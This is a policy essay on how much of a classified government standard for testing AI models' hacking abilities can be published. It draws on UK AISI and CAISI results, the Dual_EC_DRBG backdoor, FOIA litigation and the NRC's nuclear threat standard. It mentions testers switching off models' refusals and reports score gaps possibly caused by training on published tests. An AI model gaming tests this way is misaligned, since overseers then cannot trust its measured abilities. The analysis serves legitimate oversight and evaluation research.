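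A government hacking test needs stronger protection than ARC-AGI-2 because leaked hacking tasks could help someone attack a utility, while leaked reasoning puzzles can only spoil the test. Tasks are also hard to hide from a model's developer, since they have to pass through the developer's computers if the model runs there. ARC Prize calls its set "semi-private" because a limited number of third parties may have seen the tasks. Testers who need complete secrecy must run the model on computers that the developer cannot monitor, which is a practical reason for the classified environments in CAISI's agreements.

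*AgentCyberRange*, by contrast, makes its simulated networks public. It argues that open testing is becoming necessary to observe offensive capabilities under realistic and reproducible conditions. Another simulated network with well-known flaws gives criminals little that they cannot already find, so its release weakens the claim that every hacking test must be secret, but not the case for hiding flaws that nobody has fixed.

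Tasks should also stay secret for much less than the default ten-year term, because hacking tests can become too easy within months. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in one of UK AISI's test suites on every attempt. An agency could publish such tasks once it had replaced them and the software makers had fixed the flaws they relied on, although the old tasks would still give developers some idea of the new ones.

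### The method of drawing out the model's best performance

Some of the methods testers use to find out the most a model can do are worth keeping secret because they could help in a real attack. These include custom hacking software and prompts that switch off a model's refusals. The number of attempts and the computing budget don't need to be secret, and the public cannot interpret a score without them.

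The UK AI Security Institute's results show why the token budget matters. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long a task can be, in hours of expert work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. The institute allows each model 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) per task, and acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. When it removed the limit, success rates were too high to calculate the estimate. On The Last Ones, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and expected the newest models to improve further with more.

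A secret standard that limits tests to 2.5 million tokens could miss a model that would be very dangerous in the hands of a well-funded attacker. Publishing the limit would let outside experts object, and an adversary would learn only that a larger token budget gives better results, which UK AISI has already published. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government publication, recommends that evaluators document their metrics, datasets and procedures. An agency could follow most of this advice by naming the types of tools it uses and withholding the custom tools themselves.

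### The threshold

Judge Warren wrote in the *Progressive* case that the public did not need technical details to debate nuclear policy. That reasoning supports keeping the test tasks secret, but the threshold for restricting a model is a policy decision. If officials restrict a model only when it can break into 30 test networks rather than 10, they accept a greater chance of attacks in return for fewer restrictions on useful models. The public cannot debate that tradeoff if the number is secret.

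American export controls show that a government can publish exact limits for sensitive technology. The Commerce Control List, which lists the controlled goods, covers encryption with symmetric keys (the secret numbers that lock and unlock a message) longer than 56 bits. An October 2022 rule restricted sales to China of AI chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The processing score is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

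The chip rule also shows that companies tune products to a published limit. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip for Chinese customers with the same processing score but a data rate cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-rate test and tightened the rule.

AI capabilities are harder to regulate this way. Any engineer can read a key length or a data rate from a product's specifications and get the same answer, but a model's hacking score depends on which tasks it is given and how testers elicit its abilities. A published AI threshold is therefore less informative than a chip limit. It is also harder to exploit, because a developer that has never seen the tasks does not know how its model will score, whereas Nvidia knew exactly how its chips would score.

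If officials still want to keep the number secret, they could describe the threshold in terms of human work. For example, a model might meet the threshold if it succeeds four times out of five at attacks that take an expert a full working day. The public could debate that rule without seeing the tasks. But it would be difficult to test whether a model meets it, because UK AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and experts have timed only a little over a third of its suite. The times for the rest are estimates.

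A fixed threshold may also not need to stay secret for long. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it grows almost sixfold in a year. Most leading models would soon be well above any fixed threshold, so few of their developers would benefit from knowing exactly where it was. Officials would have a stronger reason for secrecy if they kept raising the threshold to catch only the best models.

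### The model's result

UK AISI published results for Claude Mythos Preview even though Anthropic was withholding the model from the public. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack called "The Last Ones", which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts, though with so few attempts the increase could easily be chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

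Spies could use an exact score to work out which unreleased model is most worth stealing. Anthropic had already announced the model's hacking skills, so UK AISI's figures added little to that danger. A list of the attacks a model succeeds at would help criminals more, and UK AISI did not publish one. The institute is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe, so its results had no automatic consequence. A developer therefore had less to gain from lowering its model's score than it would under a standard with a threshold.

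CAISI's reports were more detailed. The Department of Commerce assigned it to lead unclassified evaluations when it was set up, and it published scores for both Chinese and American models. According to NIST's announcement, CAISI's 2025 study of DeepSeek compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. CAISI also published its cyber scores for each benchmark in a later report on Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model.

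In May 2026, CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a test built from 285 hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and DeepSeek's model an estimated 32%. The report named all nine benchmarks and gave the token budgets for the hacking and programming tests. It also described CAISI's formula for combining the scores. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

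p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI converts ability into a points scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about twelve times DeepSeek's. An agency can use a formula like this to publish a comparison that includes secret tasks, though readers still have to trust that it ran the tests properly.

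The same report supports the argument for private tasks. DeepSeek's own results suggested that its model matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI put it about eight months behind and found weaker results on benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported. Two of these used private tasks, so training on published tests may explain part of the gap, but it cannot easily explain all of it, because DeepSeek also did worse on the hacking test, which CAISI built from challenges on a university's platform.

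CAISI also put some findings into words, judging in a 21-page report that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at cyber operations. The June publication halt was not complete, since CAISI has since released preliminary results for another Chinese model, Kimi K3. In that evaluation, it disabled the system-level safeguards of closed American models. These reports are a better precedent for publishing results than for publishing decisions, because CAISI was comparing models and did not have to decide whether one had exceeded a threshold.

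An agency that publishes both scores and decisions will gradually reveal its threshold. Suppose it announces that a model that breached 28 networks is not covered, but one that breached 33 is. If the decision depends only on the score, the threshold must lie between 29 and 33, and each new result could narrow the range. The agency can prevent this by publishing scores in broad bands, such as "25 to 40 networks".

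### The decision and the consequence

An adversary gains nothing useful from knowing which official decides. A decision about an unreleased model can be more sensitive, because it confirms that the model is worth stealing. The agency could wait to publish the decision until the model's general release, when anyone can use the model and the developer has often already described its abilities. If the agency never publishes the decision, the public cannot tell whether the standard has ever affected a model. The reasons for the decision may need more protection than the decision when they draw on intelligence about who might misuse the model.

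Most of the consequence can also be public. Developers need to know it before they volunteer, and outsiders need to know it to judge whether it is strong enough to reduce the risk. The hardest decision is whether to name the trusted partners. Hackers could use a public list of organizations with early access to decide where to look for the model, and some of the partners may have weak security. But a secret list makes favoritism easy to hide. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the selection criteria and the number of partners in each sector at the start, and to name the partners after the general release, once early access has ended.

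### One cyber standard in two versions

The table applies this analysis to the water-utility standard. As before, the details are invented.

| Part of the standard | Classified text | Publishable version |
|---|---|---|
| The risk | Unskilled criminals use a model to break into water utilities. An intercepted message shows that one group plans to attack a named city. | Unskilled criminals use a model to break into water utilities. |
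| The test tasks | The files, flaws and answer keys for fifty simulated networks | There are fifty simulated utility networks, each of which would take an expert between two and twenty hours to breach. The agency publishes old tasks after it has replaced them and the makers have fixed the flaws. |
| The method of drawing out the model's best performance | The testers' prompts, their custom hacking software and their technique for switching off refusals | Testers provide hacking software, switch off refusals and allow ten attempts at each network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. |
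| The threshold | 30 networks breached | The model can breach more than half of the networks without human help. The exact number is secret. |
| The model's result | 34 networks breached, with a list of them and a full record of each attempt | Between 25 and 40 networks breached |
| The decision, and who makes it | The agency head's signed finding, with intelligence on likely attackers | The agency head decides on the score alone and announces the decision on the day of the model's general release. |
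| The consequence | The names of twelve utilities, their contacts and the security arrangements for their access | Defenders at twelve utilities use the model for a month before its general release. The agency publishes the selection criteria now and the names after the release. |

A foreign spy or a criminal would learn little from the right-hand column. A citizen could use it to argue that the agency should test for biological risks too, or that ten attempts are too few. But two models could both appear in the band of 25 to 40 networks and receive opposite decisions. The publishable version alone would not show whether this was because one breached 27 networks and the other 34, or because the agency head favored one of the developers.

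## How secrecy limits error correction and equal treatment

When a government hides a safety standard, fewer people can find its flaws, and the agency that wrote it may apply it without any outside check. Officials can also withhold more than security requires, and companies that know the rules can plan around them while their competitors guess. In the best-documented example of these problems, the NSA supplied a random-number generator for a public cryptography standard. By 2005, several experts knew that whoever had designed the generator might be able to predict its output, but the government did not advise against using it until 2013.

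### How many people look for flaws

Suppose the water-utility test contains a scoring error that records some successful break-ins as failures. If each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of spotting it, the chance that at least one of n reviewers does so is

P = 1 − 0.8ⁿ

Three reviewers find the error in a test 49% of the time, and twenty find it 99% of the time. On these numbers, if only three cleared officials may read a test, its error is about as likely to be missed as found.

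Reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same errors, so their chances of finding one are not independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody in the group can recognize a particular error, and that otherwise each member has a 40% chance of spotting it. Each reviewer's overall chance is 20%, but three reviewers find the error 39% of the time, and twenty find it only 50% of the time. Adding more people from the same agency would hardly help, while adding a few engineers who run water utilities might help a great deal. An agency could do that without publishing anything, by giving clearances to a varied group of outsiders.

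Public review of the tasks could also show attackers which attacks the test overlooks. That is a good reason to have reviewers with security clearances check the tasks, while outsiders check the number of attempts and the token budget for mistakes.

### The Dual_EC_DRBG random-number generator

Encryption depends on secret keys that nobody can guess. Computers gather only a little true randomness, so they use a generator to stretch it into a long series of numbers. In 2006 NIST approved four such generators, including the Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator, or Dual_EC_DRBG. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs its history from public records and released emails.

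The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them together. Adding P to itself s times gives the point sP. This is easy to compute, but someone who sees only P and sP cannot feasibly work out s. The generator keeps a secret number s and writes x(sP) for the horizontal coordinate of sP. Each step has two parts:

1. It replaces the secret number: s₁ = x(s₀P).
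2. It computes an output from the new secret number: r₁ = x(s₁Q). It drops the first 16 of the 256 bits and releases the rest.

The next step computes s₂ = x(s₁P) and r₂ = x(s₂Q), and so on. An outsider who sees r₁ should not be able to find s₂.

But suppose the designer chose the points so that P = dQ and kept the number d. The designer sees r₁, tries the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits, and recovers the point s₁Q. Multiplying it by d gives

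d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P

The horizontal coordinate of s₁P is s₂, the next secret number, so the designer can predict everything the generator produces from then on. A secure web connection sends some random numbers openly and uses others to make secret keys, so the designer could read the open ones and calculate the keys.

Nobody can tell by looking at P and Q whether someone holds d. The only good evidence is a record of how the designer chose the two points, and NIST published the algorithm and the points without one.

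### The NSA's role and the warnings

NIST's standard listed two NIST employees, Elaine Barker and John Kelsey, as authors. Kelsey later wrote that the NSA had provided the algorithm. In an early draft he asked for help from someone who understood the mathematics, writing "I'm really blowing smoke here." In October 2004 he asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had rejected another way of generating Q, and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. The rejected method would have made it much harder for anyone to know the private key, d.

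Two researchers at the cryptography company Certicom worked out the attack by January 2005 but apparently did not report it to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which was developing a parallel standard. According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to ANSI that year. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification.

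NIST made a poor compromise by adding instructions for generating new points while recommending against doing so. Under its rules, products that used new points could not be certified. In the spring of 2006, academic papers also showed that the output was measurably biased, but NIST published the standard in June without correcting the bias.

The United States had meanwhile sought to add the generator to an international standard. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved a draft without it. The American delegation objected to the whole draft and supplied a 153-page replacement that included the generator. The International Organization for Standardization adopted the generator in 2005.

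Dan Shumow and Ferguson finally described the possible back door in public in August 2007, in a short talk at a cryptography conference. They showed that whoever had chosen the points could have kept the key, but they could not show that anyone had. The security writer Bruce Schneier told readers of Wired not to use the generator under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and left the algorithm in the standard. NIST thus put the burden of proof on critics who had no access to the evidence.

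Cryptographers assumed the warning had put an end to the generator, but commercial software went on using it. NIST's records showed it in dozens of commercial products, and it was the default in a widely used library from RSA Security. In September 2013, the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported on classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to the Times, the documents appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default.

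In 2014, Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and other researchers showed that the danger was practical by putting their own points, with a known d, into several software libraries. Using 16 processors, they could break a connection in about two seconds for one version of RSA's library, and in just over three hours for the hardest case they tested in Microsoft's.

The NSA's defense is that it wanted the generator for its own use. Richard George, a former technical director at the agency, said in 2014 that he had told the people who wrote the standard that nobody else would choose it because it was ugly and slow. This defense does not explain the reported payment to RSA or the instruction to Johnson. Still, nobody outside the agency has shown that the NSA holds d, and Project Bullrun, the researchers' website, does not claim to settle whether the back door was deliberate.

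### NIST's withdrawal of the algorithm and its new rules

In a September bulletin, NIST (2013) acknowledged that it had never described where the default points came from, and strongly recommended that people stop using the generator. The bulletin still identified the standard's main technical source only as "the Federal government". In April 2014, NIST (2014) removed the generator from a draft revision, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. The final revision came in June 2015 (Barker, Feldman and Witte, 2015, *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators*).

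At least two groups had identified this flaw before NIST published the standard, so counting reviewers misses part of the problem. Some of those who knew about it stayed quiet, NIST relied on the NSA for advice about the NSA's own design, and no rule required anyone to explain the points. Publication let Shumow and Ferguson warn everyone else, but it did not guarantee careful review. The open-source OpenSSL library passed government certification even though its version of the generator consistently failed its self-test.

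NIST then wrote rules for itself. It took public comments on drafts in 2014 and 2015, asked an outside advisory committee to review its process, and published the result as NISTIR 7977. In that document, NIST (2016) commits itself to nine principles, including transparency about a standard's "provenance", meaning where it came from. Several of the detailed rules address what went wrong with Dual_EC_DRBG:

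- If another agency's employees designed an algorithm, NIST will name that agency, even when the law forbids naming the individuals.
- NIST will analyze any constants in a design. P and Q were constants of this kind.
- NIST will post and answer public comments on its drafts, and will give its reasons for every substantive change.
- If secret information materially affects a standard, NIST will make every effort to publish a meaningful summary of it.

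In the document, NIST also admits that its aim of spreading strong cryptography can conflict with the missions of law enforcement and national security agencies. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, and technical staff from the two agencies meet monthly. The rules make the NSA's influence easier to see but do not remove it. They are promises by NIST, the agency that made the original mistake, and it keeps the final decision.

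NISTIR 7977 covers cryptography, so it does not bind the departments building the classified AI benchmark, but much of it would transfer easily. The government could say which agency designed each group of test tasks and publish a summary of any secret advice that changed the threshold, without releasing any tasks. The government could not publish the whole specification, the practice that let outsiders find the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG.

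### An agency that applies its own rule

Dual_EC_DRBG shows the risk of relying on a rule's author to judge its quality. NIST, which was legally responsible for that standard, could at least have rejected the NSA's advice. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA Director apparently both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. If the threshold is badly chosen, the Director would have to fault their own decision to find that too many or too few models cross it.

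The best argument for the arrangement is that the NSA probably knows more than any civilian agency about how skilled attackers operate. Giving a second agency full access would also create another place from which the test could leak. The work is less concentrated than the order's text suggests, since the framework involves officials from across the administration in the review, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But these officials all work for the same President, so their involvement protects better against technical mistakes than against political favoritism.

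CAISSI, the government's civilian testing center, could provide some independent judgment, but it is moving closer to the White House. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that, according to two former officials, the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down its findings to suit the technology industry. Others think the connection could bring it more attention and money, which it needs because its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Even a well-funded center could not correct the NSA in public while it publishes nothing, so some critics want assessors from outside government.

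### Evidence of overclassification

Officials have a personal incentive to classify too much, because releasing a damaging secret may end their career, while classifying a harmless memo rarely has consequences for them. They also have a more respectable reason for caution. They cannot know what information an adversary already has, or what it could infer by adding a new detail.

The Moynihan Commission, which Congress created to study government secrecy, concluded in 1997 that the government classified too much. Its chairman, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, pointed to about 400,000 Top Secret classification decisions in 1995 and doubted that so many secrets could cause exceptionally grave damage if disclosed. His doubt was reasonable, but the count exaggerates the number of secrets because most of the decisions were derivative. One secret quoted in a hundred memos could be counted a hundred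 times.

Decisions by the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel are better evidence, because its members read the disputed documents. Over its history, the panel has released at least part of most documents it has ruled on. This shows that agencies often withhold material that other senior officials consider safe to release. But people choose which documents to appeal, so the panel's record does not show that most classified documents should be public.

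Suppose an agency holds 10,000 classified documents and has wrongly classified 500 of them, or 5%. Researchers appeal 100 that look wrongly classified, and 70 of those turn out to be. The panel overrules the agency in 70% of appeals, although the agency classified 95% of its documents correctly.

The figures may also count a decision as reversed when the panel releases only one paragraph of a document. A document that deserved secrecy in 1985 may be harmless by the time the panel reads it, so releasing it does not prove that the original decision was wrong. Nobody appeals a document they have never heard of, so the figures could miss the worst overclassification, and the true rate is unknown. With more than 1,200 appeals already waiting, the models covered by a secret AI threshold could also be obsolete before the panel ruled on it.

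### The limits of the Freedom of Information Act

The Freedom of Information Act lets outsiders challenge secrecy in court, but they have to argue about documents they cannot read. When an agency claims that a record is classified, a judge may read it in private to check, but judges usually defer to the agency's sworn explanation if it is plausible and reasonably detailed. The requester has only the Vaughn index, the agency's list of withheld records and its reasons for withholding them, and must guess where the descriptions are wrong.

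Declassifying a finding about an AI model would not guarantee its release, because several exemptions to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) can cover the same record. For example, a 1959 law allows the NSA to withhold information about its activities whether or not it is classified, and courts accept that law as grounds for withholding records under Exemption 3. FOIA also covers only records that agencies already have, so it does not cover a developer's own files or require agencies to explain a decision.

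In Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the AI framework, the government refused the group's narrowed request for records in October 2026, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information. For the 28 messages that identify trusted partners, it also cited Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information. A developer has good reasons to hide its customer list from competitors, but the exemption also prevents the public from checking whether officials approved some companies' customers more readily than others'.

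In its letter, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, the government claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That phrase matches none of the three levels of damage in Executive Order 13526. This may only be loose drafting, but the requester can't tell from it how sensitive officials consider the text. Protect Democracy had also asked for the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the vulnerability clearinghouse, but the index lists no document that sets them out.

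The refusal came twelve weeks after the original request. A court may still order a release, but the process is too slow to correct a mistake about a particular model, because the government reviews a covered model for no more than 30 days.

### Hickok's criticism of the order

Critics of Executive Order 14409 raised many of these problems within weeks. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) argues that the order puts major judgments about AI inside an intelligence agency whose culture depends on secrecy. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, accepts that a classified benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, but objects that nothing else in the order compensates for the secrecy. The order requires no unclassified summaries for Congress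 and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

She compares this with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where agencies publish at least some of their criteria, invite comments or keep records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. The comparison is fair for the process and the reasons behind a threshold, but weaker for the test itself, because a published AI safety test, unlike a published crash test, could teach someone to cause the harm it checks for.

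Hickok is also right that secrecy could leave some developers unable to understand their own results. An engineer without a security clearance might learn that a model crossed the threshold but not which ability caused it. The company then could not check for a scoring error or reduce the dangerous ability before release.

She goes too far in writing that there is no way to use freedom of information requests. The Freedom of Information Act applies to the agencies whether or not the order mentions it, and Protect Democracy has used it. But that case has not produced the framework so far, which supports her broader point.

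Her argument about foreign trust is more speculative. She expects few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems, and thinks the order will push allies toward other suppliers. Such distrust is easy to understand, because the NSA's reported role in Dual_EC_DRBG damaged confidence in a standard used around the world. But the order does not create a public certificate, and foreign buyers may care more about price and performance than about how the United States tests a model.

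### Unequal access among developers

Secrecy affects developers unequally, because the largest ones helped shape the rules. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sent joint comments on a draft of the framework. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* cites a Politico report that they asked to continue A/B testing, in which a company compares versions of a product, without government interference, and that the White House agreed. The rule may well be sensible, but developers outside the discussion had no chance to ask for one that suited them.

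Axios reported that officials at the August briefing also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, and told them that access to a model would be restricted and logged during its review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, interprets this restriction as applying to the developer's own staff. If she is right, a startup with one model might have to stop work on its main product during a review, while a large developer could move its engineers to another model. A startup that did not know the rule could not plan for the interruption.

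Knowing the framework gives less help in evading the test. Participants reportedly heard that a covered model is closed, state-of-the-art and a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define the last two terms. A developer cannot tune its model to a threshold that officials have described so vaguely. The insiders' main advantages are that they can plan and know whom to ask when a term is unclear.

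Officials can reasonably defend briefing only some companies. Few developers can build a model near the threshold, and sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework. According to Axios, a White House official also said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented on the draft. But a month later, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials were still generally leaving smaller and open-source companies out of the conversations.

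The effect on developers of open models is harder to predict. Their exemption saves them the cost of a review, which could help them catch up with the leaders. But some fear the exemption will hurt them, Nolan reports, because customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. They do not know whether they could volunteer an open model for review to get the same benefit. A bank choosing between two models might reasonably pick the one that federal experts had tested, even though it could not find out what the test covered or whether the model had done well.

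Twenty-eight organizations asked President Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could distort the market, allow those companies to capture their regulator, and entrench their models. They also said Congress needs the framework to write good legislation. Five Democratic senators had asked in August for a public version.

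The letter asks for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepts that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some parts. "Standards" could include the exact threshold, which there is some reason to keep secret, but officials could safely publish at least some of the rest. The letter overstates the government's formal power when it refers to denying or restricting public access to models, which Section 3 of the order does not authorize. Its claim about competition is plausible but so far a prediction, because the letter names no company that has lost customers or delayed a product.

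In *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Rocco reports that Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared the framework to banking. Carson argued that outside auditors need to know how regulators define violations, and that customers need to know that their bank meets strong standards. Banking is a good comparison because its regulators also keep secrets. American examiners do not publish their ratings of individual banks, but they publish the rating system, so small and large banks can read the same criteria.

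The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* suggests that briefing open-source developers would resolve most of the competition complaint. Such briefings would help, and officials could give them without publishing anything. But customers and the public would know no more than before, and a company that officials overlooked still could not find out what its competitors had been told.

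## Publishing the process when the criteria stay secret

When an agency publishes a description of its process, outsiders can learn how it decides, including companies that officials might have overlooked when inviting people to a private briefing. But the description restrains officials only if it is specific enough for outsiders to notice a departure from it, and if someone can then make the agency comply. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes the outline of a partly secret security standard for power plants, and critics have used that outline to take the commission to court. The government's procedure for deciding whether to reveal software flaws was itself secret at first, and agencies did not follow it for about three years.

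### What a process description must contain

A useful description of the process has to cover its scope, who makes decisions, the factors they weigh, the evidence they require, time limits, possible outcomes, revision and reporting. If the agency behind the water-utility standard published only that it tests advanced models for dangerous cyber capabilities and takes appropriate action, no official could break that promise, because it rules nothing out.

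The scope states which models the agency tests and whether an updated version needs a new test. Without a stated scope, the agency could test every update from one company and ignore its rival's. The description should also name the official who decides, the people that official must consult, and anyone who can overrule the decision.

A list of permitted factors makes improper ones easier to identify. If the agency head may consider only the model's score and intelligence about likely attackers, a decision based on the developer's quarrel with the White House breaks the rule, and an inspector who reads the file can say so. The evidence requirement sets a minimum amount of proof. For example, the agency could promise that two teams will each run the full test before it finds that a model has crossed the threshold. That would make a decision based on one team's mistake less likely without revealing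 anything about the fifty networks to an attacker.

A time limit needs a starting event and a consequence if it is missed. A thirty-day limit barely constrains officials if they can choose when it starts or restart it by asking another question. The possible outcomes should be limited to a fixed list, such as "covered", "not covered" and "ten more days of testing", so that officials cannot invent a new restriction for a company they dislike.

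The revision procedure states who may change the threshold and whether a new one applies to models already under review. If the agency could lower a secret threshold from 30 networks to 25 halfway through a test, it could catch a model that had breached 27 without the developer ever knowing. The reporting duty specifies which figures the agency will publish and when, and what happens if it does not publish them. NIST's rules for cryptographic standards, NISTIR 7977, address some of these points, but no comparable document exists for the classified AI benchmark.

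### The design basis threat for nuclear plants

An American nuclear power plant must be able to defend itself against an attack of a certain strength, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls the design basis threat. The NRC issued the first version in 1977 on its own initiative, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (9th Cir. 2009). The NRC added vehicle bombs to the threat in 1994, after the first attack on the World Trade Center and an intrusion at a nuclear plant, and strengthened the standard again after September 11, 2001.

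The public part of the standard is section 73.1 of the NRC's regulations, which requires operators to use the threats it describes when they design their defenses against sabotage and the theft of nuclear material (eCFR, *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*). *Brief for Petitioners* (Nelson and Rosenbaum, 2007) quotes the pre-2007 version, which described a "determined violent external assault" by people with military training, inside help, automatic weapons and explosives. The 2007 version added attacks by several teams through different entrances, bombs carried by boat, and cyberattacks.

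The NRC withholds the number of attackers, the specific weapons and the size of the bomb. Much of this is "safeguards information", which the Atomic Energy Act allows the commission to keep from the public. The NRC gives these details to plant operators because they have to build the defenses. Executive Order 14409 does not guarantee AI developers similar access.

### Public comment and the court challenge

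On April 29, 2003, the NRC raised the design basis threat by sending operators orders with secret attachments. It had consulted industry and other government agencies but not asked for public comment. Public Citizen and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a California nuclear safety group, sued that June. They argued that the commission had rewritten a public regulation without following the legally required procedure.

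The court never ruled on that argument. In September 2004, after both sides had filed their briefs, the NRC announced that it would begin a public rulemaking. In August 2005, Congress required a rulemaking with public comment and listed 12 factors the NRC had to consider, including the potential for attacks from the air.

In public comments, Public Citizen and the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a nuclear policy group, asked the NRC to confirm that plants had to resist at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11. They did not ask for the exact number, which was secret. A terrorist would have learned the minimum from this confirmation, but not how many people it would take to overwhelm the guards.

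The NRC refused, explaining that the threat was the largest that "private security forces can reasonably be expected to defend against". The refusal probably revealed something about the secret number, since a commission whose number was well above 19 would have had less reason to object. An agency that wants to publish a minimum should therefore do so before critics propose a figure that it has to accept or reject.

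The commission also left air attacks out of the rule. Commenters had proposed surrounding vulnerable buildings with "beamhenges", shields of steel beams and cables meant to stop an airplane. The NRC answered that other federal agencies were responsible for defending against aircraft, since private guards cannot use anti-aircraft weapons, and that plants already had measures to limit damage from a crash.

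In July 2009, the Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge to the final rule by Public Citizen, Mothers for Peace and the State of New York. The court applied the "arbitrary and capricious" test, under which judges ask whether an agency considered the right matters and gave a plausible explanation, not whether it made the best choice. The majority held that Congress had required the NRC to consider air attacks but had not required it to include them in the rule. It also held that the NRC could rely on information the public had not seen, because the Atomic Energy Act allows the commission to keep it secret.

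Judge Sidney Thomas agreed about the secret information but dissented on air attacks. The NRC claimed that its detailed engineering studies had confirmed that an air attack was unlikely to damage a reactor core and release dangerous radioactivity. Thomas replied that every study in the record, including some that the NRC had commissioned, found that some plants might not withstand the impact of a commercial jet. His wording implies that the reassuring studies were not in that record. Critics could sue over the public list of factors, but the list did not enable the judges to weigh the secret evidence against the public evidence.

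### The 2006 audit of industry influence

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, read the secret part of the standard. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) is the public version of its audit of the 2003 revision, and a classified version contains the details. GAO found that the NRC's process was "generally logical and well defined". Staff screened each possible weapon or tactic by asking which groups had used it, in what kind of country, how often, and against what kind of target. GAO published these factors without identifying the disputed weapons, which is good evidence that an AI agency could publish its own screening factors.

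The staff who assessed the terrorist threat also collected the nuclear industry's comments. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, objected to the proposed size of the vehicle bomb, partly because some plants did not have enough land to keep vehicles at a safe distance. The staff then reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed.

They also dropped several weapons that the institute opposed. The institute had estimated that defending against one proposed weapon would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterward. The NRC's commissioners then removed two more weapons. According to the staff's analysis, one had been found in weapons caches in the United States, and the other was readily available and appeared in captured terrorist training videos.

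GAO concluded that the process had created the "appearance" of industry influence over the threat assessment, but not that the industry had dictated the result. NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence, and some evidence supported them. Terrorists had rarely used bombs as large as the one in the draft, and the staff rejected the industry's request to remove the threat of a violent employee. However, the staff also reasoned that the larger bomb would not be "reasonable or practical" to include, which is a judgment about what plants can afford or manage rather than what terrorists can do.

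Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further than GAO and told a House subcommittee that the audit detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence" (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*). The public evidence is suspicious but does not establish such influence, because an honest analyst could have reached the same conclusions about the bomb and the weapons.

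GAO recommended that the NRC separate its threat analysts from the industry's comments, and the commission largely did so. According to GAO's follow-up, the analysts now give senior management an initial assessment before they can collect comments, and another branch evaluates the comments first.

GAO also recommended explicit criteria for what a private security force can reasonably handle. NRC officials objected that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. In the final rule a year later, the NRC acknowledged that it had deliberately left the standard undefined to keep its flexibility, as the Ninth Circuit noted. This standard could affect the outcome more than any other factor, yet the commissioners can describe almost any choice as reasonable.

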